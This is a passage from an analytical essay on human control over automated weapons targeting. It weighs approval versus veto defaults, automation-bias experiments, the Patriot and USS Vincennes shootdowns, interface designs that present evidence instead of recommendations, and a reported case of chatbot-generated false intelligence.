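| 2. Software lists targets and a person chooses | Compare the targets, and ask whether the law permits attacking any of them | No attack | A dangerous target escapes |
| 3. Software selects a target and a person must approve | Look for reasons against a single proposal | No attack | A dangerous target escapes |
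| 4. Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Notice the proposal, find any reason against it and act in time | Attack | A wrongful attack goes ahead |
| 5. Software selects and attacks alone | Nothing during the attack | Attack | No operator is there to correct a mistake |

An operator who starts the attack has to notice the truck beside the farm building, work out what it is and decide whether to attack it. Sharkey treats this as the ideal, provided that his five conditions for meaningful control also hold. Those conditions matter because an operator can start an attack without thinking carefully. The anxious police officers who shot surrendering suspects, for example, had no machine advising them. Without proposals, however, a person searching hours of video will miss vehicles that software would find.

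An operator choosing from a list of four vehicles can easily start asking which one to attack before settling whether any of them is a legitimate target. The real rocket carrier may also be missing from the list, leaving only vehicles that resemble it. Sharkey thinks this level could be acceptable if operators demonstrably deliberate about each target, but he worries that a rushed operator may take the top entry on a ranked list. Software that proposes targets also produces more of them, and faster, even when every target is lawful. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) treats this growth in scale and speed as separate from any influence on the operator's judgment.

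An operator who is asked to approve a target has one proposal to criticise, and criticising it well requires thinking of an explanation that the screen does not offer. Sharkey rejects this level because of automation bias. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argues that an interface can also become a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from a killing because the computer seems to have decided on it. She draws on older research, such as Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, and did not measure the effect in weapons operators.

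A veto requires the same critical assessment within a time limit, and the operator must also act on the result. If the operator is still unsure when the time runs out, the weapon attacks. Sharkey objects that a short window leaves no time for doubt. He also objects to the default itself, because an attack that goes ahead unless somebody intervenes undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

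Sharkey rejects the last level, too, because the software both selects the target and attacks it.

### Why approval and veto differ

The default changes abruptly between approval and veto, although the numbering suggests a steady decline in human control. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare an approval requirement to a gate, which nothing passes until a person acts, and a veto window to a switch, which lets a person divert a process that otherwise runs without them. A routine sign-off still counts as a gate if the process cannot continue without it.

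The default determines what happens to targets the operator never reviews. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, and an operator judges 80 of them correctly but never reviews the other 20, of which 2 are mistaken. If the system needs approval to attack, it attacks none of the 20, so it misses 18 legitimate targets and avoids 2 wrongful attacks. If it attacks unless the operator vetoes, it attacks all 20, including the 2 mistaken ones. Requiring approval is clearly better when the targets are vehicles near a village, but when they are missiles approaching a ship, it lets 18 missiles through.

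Approval has this advantage only if operators examine each target before approving it. An operator who clears a backlog by approving everything causes the same 2 wrongful attacks that occur under the veto, and leaves a record that makes it look as if a person considered them.

Vetoes create a different problem because the record doesn't show why an operator did nothing. Baum and Laux point out that a person who watches carefully and chooses not to intervene still contributes something, because they would have stopped a bad decision. But from the outside, they look the same as someone who has stopped paying attention. An armed force that counts vetoes cannot tell whether a low number reflects good software or inattentive operators unless it also tests how often they veto targets it knows are wrong.

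### The Tomahawk experiment

Sharkey's main experimental evidence against approval comes from a test of a Tomahawk missile interface in which the participants did not approve anything. The fullest account of the test is Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk that operators could redirect in flight, for example towards an enemy launcher that had just revealed its position by transmitting. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, and the researchers wanted to know how much the computer should help an operator choose which one to redirect.

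Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia took part in the experiment. They had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz that six others failed. Each student solved two problems on paper. After a spoken briefing, the student studied a projected map and a printed grid showing which missiles could reach which targets and how much time remained to redirect them, then circled a missile to send to a new target. A fellow student timed the decision.

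The experiment compared giving students a ranked list with giving them no advice. Only one of the two problems had shaded circles on the grid, which ranked three possible missiles, with a black circle for the best fit. Half the students also had intelligence that the computer's algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether or not it was correct. The ranking made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but students with an incorrect ranking gave significantly more wrong answers than those with a correct one (p = 0.024).

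The result is weaker than Sharkey's summary suggests. The wrong recommendation always came with extra intelligence to consider, so some of the additional errors may reflect a harder problem. Cummings and Guerlain also used a statistical test meant for paired answers, although different students apparently received the correct and incorrect recommendations. The students only had to decide which missile to send, not whether the target was legitimate. They chose from a ranked list, which is closer to the level of control Sharkey conditionally accepts than to the level he uses the experiment to criticize. The 2006 article he names as his source discusses automation bias but does not report the experiment.

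In response to this result, Cummings and Guerlain divided the work differently in their next prototype. The computer ruled out missiles that could not do the job, for instance because they lacked fuel or had the wrong warhead, and displayed the rest without ranking them. This spared the operator a tedious search through 128 missiles but left the final comparison to a person, who might have information the computer lacked.

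### Automating information or automating the decision

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested a similar division in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen participants decided which enemy targets to engage and with which friendly units. In one condition, the software only organised the information they needed. In three others, it recommended engagements, narrowing the choice to a different degree in each. The researchers also set the software to be right 80 percent of the time for some of the work and 60 percent for the rest.

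People worked faster with reliable automation than by hand. When the software was right 80 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more in all three versions that recommended a decision than in the version that only organised information. At 60 percent reliability, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of help. A likely explanation for the difference at 80 percent is that people given a recommendation can skip comparing the options, while people given only organised information still have to compare them and can notice that something does not fit.

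The sample was small, but other research fits the pattern. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with in-flight icing. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, designers have it display the state of the aircraft without telling the pilot what to do. For the truck beside the farm building, a comparable design would mark every vehicle in the area and point out the long objects on the truck's bed, but would not recommend a target.

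People check a system less when it is nearly always right, so better software does not remove the problem. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software makes fewer errors, so the total number of mistakes can still fall, but armed forces cannot assume that the operator will catch the same share of the software's errors as before.

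Sharkey's levels don't distinguish a list of every vehicle in view from a list of recommended targets. Both belong to his second level, but Rovira and colleagues' results suggest that they could affect an operator quite differently. Whether the software recommends any targets may matter more than whether it recommends one or three.

### Judging before or after seeing the machine's answer

Designers who keep the software's recommendation can still choose when the operator sees it. An operator who judges the scene first gives a second opinion, while one who has already seen the recommendation tends to look for evidence that supports it. Baum and Laux point out more generally that two people with equal power over a decision can differ in whether they form their judgment independently or through the system.

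If the operator judges a target before seeing the software's answer, their disagreements show which cases to re-examine. Suppose both must decide whether a vehicle is military. The operator alone is right 80 percent of the time, the software is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 74 percent of cases and be right in about 97 percent of those. The other 26 percent need another look. If the operator sees the software's answer first and always adopts it, they will always agree but be right only 90 percent of the time, with no disagreements to show which cases to re-examine. Real errors are seldom unrelated, since a blurred image can mislead both, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

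In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal, Arrese and Matute tested whether the timing of AI support affects people's judgments. Participants in two experiments judged defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system, which some received before giving their own judgment and others afterwards. Incorrect support reduced accuracy, particularly when participants received it first. Judging a defendant and judging a target both involve evidence against a person, but these participants were not in battle or deciding whether to kill.

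In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner asked participants to distinguish enemies from civilians in a visual task designed to leave them uncertain, and then make a simulated decision about whether to kill. After participants gave their own answer, a robot offered its opinion, which disagreed with theirs at random. Across two experiments, participants reversed their decision in most of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. Participants trusted a more human-looking robot only slightly more than the least human-looking one, and whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference.

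Random advice is so damaging because it can lead people to abandon correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person is right 70 percent of the time and gives way to 60 percent of random disagreements. When the robot disagrees, the person's accuracy falls to 46 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Judging first therefore does not protect an operator who has little basis for the judgment. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no better evidence to settle the question, and were probably right to feel unsure. An operator who can replay the video and point to the pipes on the truck has more reason to keep a first answer. Requiring operators to record that answer is a form of cognitive forcing, and it takes time they may not have.

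### Who gives way to the machine

How readily people defer to AI advice varies with how much they know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The survey took place in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar, so the share of people at each level of knowledge has probably changed.

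Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail, and they gave a first answer before seeing any advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, the estimated probability of switching to wrong AI advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it.

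The cadets differed from the public in many ways besides military education. They had volunteered for the study, took it three years later and had more experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the result but acknowledge they cannot prove it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, which is a reason for caution about relying on training alone.

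Cadets also changed their answer more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But they had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. Trusting tested systems is sensible, but it can mislead operators when the claim of testing is false or when the tests took place in conditions unlike the present ones.

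Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The figure is hard to interpret as distrust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials is roughly what they would have if they included every easy round with AI advice. Many of the rejections may therefore come from participants who had already answered correctly.

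*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides stronger evidence of distrust. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence that participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. This is contrary to the common fear of automation bias. However, participants in an experiment cannot kill anyone, and they do not have a superior waiting for a list of approved targets. The Australian Army Research Centre also describes simulations of lethal decisions, from which the researchers suggest that people working with an AI tool may sometimes ignore its data.

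None of these newer studies repeats the Tomahawk or Rovira experiment, so they do not overturn the finding that recommendations can make errors worse. But they make it unsafe to assume that soldiers will generally approve whatever a machine proposes. Aversion to machine advice might protect civilians when the advice is to attack, but could endanger them when the system correctly warns that a target is civilian.

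Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes* as a deadly example of such aversion. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Cummings attributes the disaster to the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew had to work this out themselves, and they believed the climbing airliner was descending towards them. If she is right, the crew misunderstood the system more than they distrusted it, and a different default would not have shown them that the airliner was climbing.

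### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, twice shot down aircraft on their own side. On 23 March 2003 one destroyed a British Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator, and on 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Sharkey and Cummings both date these events to 2004 and refer to three dead pilots, although Cummings cites an Army report on the operations from 2003.

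Sharkey presents both shootdowns as errors caused by the demand for a fast veto. Cummings writes that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, that their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that they lacked training in such a complex system. But the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado described a different sequence in its findings, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004.

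The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted broad criteria for such missiles. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of a fault in its equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and launched a missile in what they believed was self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

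On this account, the crew acted on a false label, and doing nothing would probably have saved the Tornado. The case is a better example of the danger of approving a machine's classification under pressure than of a missed veto. It also shows that the form of control can do little when the crew lacks independent evidence. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not use the wider picture of air traffic available to other units.

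The second shootdown is a clearer example of a dangerous default. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system reported a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to readiness. The officer had not ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could. In a system that waits for approval, the same order would only have prepared the launchers. Anyone issuing such an order needs to know whether the system will fire without further approval.

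A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The task force thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, a rate invented here for illustration, it would have produced about ten false missiles, slightly more than the nine real ones. The task force recommended giving operators more control by changing the software, displays and training.

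### When seconds count

Sharkey rejects both approval and veto for all weapons. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini think a single rule would be too permissive for some weapons and too strict for others. They propose "if-then" rules that match each use of a weapon to one of Sharkey's levels, which they reword slightly, based on what the weapon is for, where it is used and how it works.

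By default, a person would have to start the attack or choose among targets that the software suggests. States could agree on exceptions. Approval could be enough when people have selected the target during planning, or when the weapon operates in a controlled setting and a person confirms that no civilians are present. A veto could be enough when systems such as the Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS defend occupied sites or vehicles against incoming rockets, shells or missiles. Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering over an area, learning or operating in a swarm, would bring the requirement closer to the default. No exception would allow a weapon to select and attack targets without further human involvement.

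Part of Sharkey's objection does not apply to these defensive systems, because the presumption of civilian status does not cover an incoming rocket. The people the system protects could also die while it waits for approval. His objection that operators have no time to deliberate still holds, but Amoroso and Tamburrini in effect answer that a brief veto can be an adequate safeguard when the target is a munition.

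Some military writers also accept the veto for the fastest threats. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) consider defence against hypersonic weapons. They prefer management by consent, in which the system waits for the operator's approval, because it keeps operators engaged and reduces automation bias. They accept management by exception, in which the system proceeds unless the operator stops it, only when almost no time remains. Like Sharkey, they regard the veto as a poor arrangement when there is time for anything better. They also want systems to warn operators early and reduce automation as conditions deteriorate, so that control does not fail suddenly. Cowen and Williams work for a defence contractor that specialises in human factors, and their essay offers proposals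 for testing but no experimental results.

The Patriot is a hard case for any exception based on a weapon's purpose. It was defending against missiles, but it fired on crewed aircraft because it classified them as missiles. A rule that lets a system attack munitions unless the operator vetoes protects pilots only if the system can reliably tell aircraft from munitions where it operates. Amoroso and Tamburrini's condition about where a force uses a weapon could cover this, if it took account of friendly and civilian air traffic as well as civilians on the ground. A battery on an isolated ship might then be allowed to fire unless the operator vetoed, while the same battery near a busy air corridor would have to wait for approval.

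Designers could also set the default separately for each object the system detects. A system might fire automatically at anything flying faster than an aircraft can, and wait for approval before attacking anything slower. Under this rule, the crew would have had to approve an attack on a Tornado at its true speed. The rule would not help if the sensor data were false, and in the second shootdown the system had mistaken an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

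## How evidence, uncertainty and alternatives are displayed

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could have held fire, but they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have given them a reason to. An operator who may refuse a target needs grounds for doing so, and a remote operator usually has to find them on a screen. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that such operators perceive the machine only through its interface. They also have to intervene through it when events on the ground overturn the plan.

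### What the operator needs to see

Suppose again that software has labelled the truck beside the farm building a rocket carrier. The operator cannot check the label without seeing the evidence behind it, which here means the video frames the software used and the part of the image that most influenced the label. That part might be the long objects on the truck's bed or something irrelevant, such as the building.

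The operator also needs to know where each piece of evidence came from and how old it is. An intelligence report that describes the farm as a rocket store is weaker evidence if it is eight months old, and two reports that agree are weaker evidence if they share a source. Suppose the operator starts with a 20 percent chance that the truck carries rockets, then receives two reports, each four times as likely to arrive if the truck carries rockets as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, the chance should rise to 80 percent. If both repeat the same intercepted phone call, it should rise only to 50 percent. A screen that shows each report only as a green tick would look the same in both cases.

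Missing evidence is harder to display, because an empty space on a screen can mean several things. "No civilians seen" may mean that a camera searched the whole yard, or that no camera pointed at it. Sharkey's observer, who sees a man firing a rifle but not the wolf he is shooting at, would benefit from a display that marked the area outside the camera's view as unsearched. Missing evidence of another kind may have been decisive in a real case. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, describes an investigation into a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in late February 2026. Investigators reportedly found that an analyst's note had been missed and that separate systems had not shared their data. A targeting display cannot show a note held in a database it is not connected to, but it can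 list the databases that nobody has searched.

Operators can easily misread uncertainty when it is shown as a number. For example, software might recognise 90 percent of rocket carriers and mistake 5 percent of ordinary trucks for them. If 10 of the 1,000 trucks in a district carry rockets, the software will flag 9 of those and about 50 others, so a flagged truck has roughly a 15 percent chance of being a rocket carrier. An operator who has read that the software is "90 percent accurate" could easily believe the chance is 90 percent. A more useful display would show how often similar flags have proved correct in similar places, if those records exist. It would also distinguish doubts the operator can resolve, such as those caused by a blurred image, from doubts that will remain after further examination.

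Finally, the display must show a rival explanation. For example, it could show that the truck may be carrying irrigation pipes, and list an observation that would help to settle the question, such as whether the truck has a launching frame. If De Neys is right that competing intuitions prompt people to deliberate, showing a plausible rival could also make the operator stop and check.

All of this takes up space and attention, and designers can't settle what to include by asking operators what they would like to see. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and found that existing displays did not meet the needs of their work. But they chose not to base their designs on the experts' preferences for particular displays, because their earlier research had found that people have poor intuitions about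 which formats help them. Designers therefore have to measure how well operators decide with a display, whether or not operators like it.

### Recommending an answer or presenting the evidence

The same software can present its results in several ways, each leaving a different amount of work to the operator. The table shows four of them for the truck.

| Form of display | What appears on the screen | What the operator still has to do |
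|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Rocket carrier | Think of another explanation unaided |
| Ranked list | 1. Rocket carrier; 2. Truck carrying pipes; 3. Unknown vehicle | Judge whether the order is right |
| Unranked set | The same three explanations, in no order of likelihood | Find evidence that separates them |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Observations for and against each explanation | Weigh the observations and ask what is missing |

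A ranked list at least shows the operator that other explanations exist. But it doesn't show how close their scores are, since 41 and 39 produce the same order as 90 and 5. It also may not show what the ranking measures. Targets could be listed by certainty, military value or ease of attack, and an operator who confuses these measures may attack the most valuable target believing it is the most certain.

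An unranked set avoids these problems but takes more time, and it can still steer the operator, because some item has to come first on any list and a hurried person may treat it as the favourite. Designers can avoid this by marking the options on a map. They also have to decide what to leave out. When Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from their Tomahawk display, the computer still eliminated unsuitable missiles. That is harmless when a missile lacks fuel, but software that silently eliminated the innocent explanations for a truck could do harm. Their experiment had compared a ranking with no advice, so it does not show how well the students would have chosen from the same three missiles without a ranking.

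Computer scientist Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that decision aids stop recommending answers. Most aids recommend an answer and may then explain it. Miller objects that this gives people something to accept or reject but does little to help them form their own judgment. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each, even those its model rates as unlikely. An operator could ask what evidence suggests that the truck is carrying pipes, and would get an answer even if the model rated rockets as much more likely.

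In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested showing people evidence for and against each hypothesis as they estimated house prices. Participants who received this evidence decided more accurately than those who received a recommendation. They also relied on the software less than those who received either a recommendation or only an explanation. However, under-reliance increased slightly, meaning that people made less use of the software's help when it would have led them to the right answer. This would matter more on a ship under missile attack than in valuing a house.

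The result favours removing recommendations when there is time to weigh evidence, but it concerns house prices, which are easier to judge than military targets because nobody disguises a house to mislead the person assessing it. An operator who already suspects rockets could also read only the evidence for rockets, and evaluative AI would then give them stronger grounds for the same mistake. The display will also omit the evidence for the right hypothesis if neither the operator nor the designer thinks of it, for example that a goatherd is shooting at a wolf.

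### The USS Vincennes

Well before anyone proposed evaluative AI, the US Navy built a display that set out evidence for and against a threat. It built the display after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14, and all 290 people on board died.

The first official account made the mistake sound reasonable. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an aircraft flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving, and outside the normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his statements with the findings of the later official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, which found that the airliner had been flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour, climbing, and had stayed within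 the corridor.

The ship's recordings showed that the airliner was climbing. Fogarty's report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), therefore treats the disaster largely as a failure to use correct data. Investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. Once some of the crew believed an F-14 was approaching, they reported that the aircraft was descending when it was not. These findings fit Cummings's criticism of the display, which left the crew to work out changes in altitude themselves.

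The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports Crowe as saying that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fighting. The climb, the corridor and the moderate speed all suggested that the aircraft was harmless, but nobody put these facts together for him. The Navy faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. A different officer might have checked it, but a display that grouped the aircraft's climb, corridor and speed would have made the contradiction visible to several people at once.

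### The Navy's decision aid

The research programme that followed, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), studied officers in a ship's combat information centre, the room from which they direct its defence. It produced a prototype decision aid to use alongside the existing displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe the aid in *Implications of Decision-Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998). The aid's designers assumed, as Klein and his colleagues had found, that officers usually recognise a situation and only sometimes have to build an explanation of it, so they made separate modules for the two kinds of thinking.

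One module plotted the selected aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, along with its recent path and the range of each side's weapons. An officer could see from the shape of the line that an aircraft was climbing, without comparing numbers from memory. Another module compared the aircraft's behaviour with what was typical of particular kinds of aircraft. A third, the response manager, laid out the planned warnings and defensive actions against the distance remaining, so that officers could see which were due and which they had already carried out. A list with alerts showed the aircraft and ships that most needed attention.

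The module closest to Miller's proposal, called the basis for assessment, took a possible assessment of an aircraft, such as threat or non-threat, and arranged the data under it in three groups: evidence for it, evidence against it, and assumptions an officer would have to make for it to be true. For example, to believe that Flight 655 was attacking, an officer would have had to assume that an attacking pilot would climb steadily along a civilian route. People seldom notice such an assumption while making it, and they may find it hard to accept once they see it written down.

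Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins tested the prototype in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996). Eight experienced Navy teams worked through simulated peacekeeping operations near a coast, using their current system either alone or with the aid. With the aid, the teams had significantly fewer conversations to clarify what was going on. They also identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early in the scenario and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

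The participants were professionals doing something close to their real work, which makes the test more relevant than most laboratory studies of advice. But eight teams is a small sample, and because they used the modules together, it is unclear whether the evidence columns or the altitude plot helped most. None of the three improvements measures mistaken attacks, either. Acting more often against real threats is valuable, but the failure on the *Vincennes* was attacking a harmless aircraft. Earlier identification should help crews both to act against threats and to avoid such mistakes, although an aid could in principle make them quicker to act without making them better at holding back.

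### Showing an automated agent's plan, reasoning and expected outcome

The Navy's aid displayed evidence about other people's aircraft. Later military software also proposes actions, such as which drone to send along which route, so the person supervising it has to understand the software as well as the situation. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out what a display should reveal about such software. It adapts the three parts of situation awareness, which are perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

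Level 1 of the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 shows the agent's reasoning for the proposal and the constraints it considered. Level 3 shows what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. For example, an agent might propose sending a drone over the farm (level 1) because an earlier camera pass missed the far side of the truck (level 2), and predict a 70 percent chance of a clear view before dark (level 3).

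Chen and colleagues judge a display by how often operators accept the agent's proposals when it is right and override them when it is wrong. Greater trust is not their purpose, because people should trust an agent less if the display reveals that it is unreliable. Chen and colleagues also distinguish two bad responses to a wrong proposal. The operator may accept it, or may reject it and then make a different mistake, as some of Shaw and Nave's hurried participants did. The second response is a particular danger for an operator who has to reroute a drone and cannot simply hold fire.

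They also suggest that in an urgent situation an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected result. This saves reading time, but it removes the information an operator would use to find a fault. An operator who sees only "target destroyed, no civilians harmed" can't tell whether the software checked the yard.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the three levels in a simulation (*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, 2016). Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. In three of the eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because the agent had not taken into account information such as a commander's intentions. Participants performed better as the display added first the agent's reasoning and then its predictions, and they did so without taking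 longer or having a higher workload. Their trust also rose, which is reasonable if the agent had become easier to check, but worrying if people trusted it more simply because the screen looked more thorough.

*The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows that giving operators more information can worsen their decisions. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from headquarters. A route-planning agent suggested route changes and was right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw only the suggestions, another also saw the agent's reason, and a third saw the reason and how long ago the agent had received the information behind it. Participants who saw the reason performed better and accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Adding the age of the information reversed some of this improvement,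 lowering performance and leading people to accept more wrong suggestions.

This result complicates the advice that displays should show how old evidence is. Participants probably did not know what to make of the age. An hour-old report of fog might or might not still hold, and a busy person who cannot tell may leave the question to the machine. The age of a report is useful if the operator also knows how quickly that kind of fact changes. A display could mark an hour-old sighting of a car as probably out of date and an hour-old sighting of a bridge as still good. That design would need its own experiment, but the result is a reason not to rely on timestamps alone.

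### When explanations make errors more convincing

The agent's reasons helped people in the convoy, who could compare those reasons with a map and other reports. Language models can explain almost any answer, right or wrong, and the reader often has nothing to compare the explanation with.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided links to sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency, such as two statements that could not both be true. Inconsistencies are flaws, but they gave people a reason to doubt the answer, so a designer who removes these inconsistencies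 to make explanations read smoothly may also remove a useful warning.

Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to sound hesitant where the model's internal measure of confidence was low, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

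Neither study involved soldiers, threats or moving targets, and a multiple-choice answer is easier to check than a person's intentions. But both concern how people respond to fluent text, and military staff now read a good deal of it. The studies suggest that people accept more wrong answers when an explanation gives reasons to believe the machine but no independent way to check it. An example is "The vehicle is a rocket carrier because its shape and behaviour match known rocket carriers". If the display instead says "The software relied mainly on these four pipes; here is the frame; no second camera has seen them", the operator at least knows where to look.

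Designers might respond by showing more of how the software works, for instance in a dashboard of the factors that influenced its result. Puscas considers such efforts important but warns that they complicate the interaction, which can weaken human control. An operator with 20 seconds may do better with one photograph than with a chart of forty factors.

### A false report in a familiar format

Evidence can be separated from its source long before it reaches an operator. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report. The account comes from four unnamed sources.

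Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put this finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials looked more closely, discovered how the report had been produced and called off the operation.

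The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. A colleague who saw the chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen might have recognised it and asked where it came from. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the finished document as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate. Military readers take the standard format as a sign that somebody has checked the contents. That was a fair inference when an analyst had to do the formatting, but once software can do it in seconds, the format is no longer evidence of checking.

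A banner stating that AI had helped to write the report would have helped only a little. If most reports carry the banner, readers will stop noticing it, and it does not identify which claim to doubt, which here was the claim about the cargo. If the report had shown the manifest's wording next to the conclusion and marked the step between them as the chatbot's inference, an officer who knew about shipping or nuclear equipment could have questioned that inference before anyone launched an aircraft. When officials did ask what the conclusion was based on, they found the error in time to stop the boarding.

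The story needs some caution because CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three US senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. Their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike in Minab, Iran. That would be a failure to show the age of evidence rather than a failure to show its source.

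### Schwarz's objection

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that better displays can solve the problem. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she rejects the common assumption that a weapon system is a tool that waits for its user's instructions. She thinks that people and software form a single arrangement in which the software influences what people notice, which options they consider and what they regard as a good decision. In her view, the interface is part of that influence, often without the user noticing, so an improved display would still steer the operator, but in a different way.

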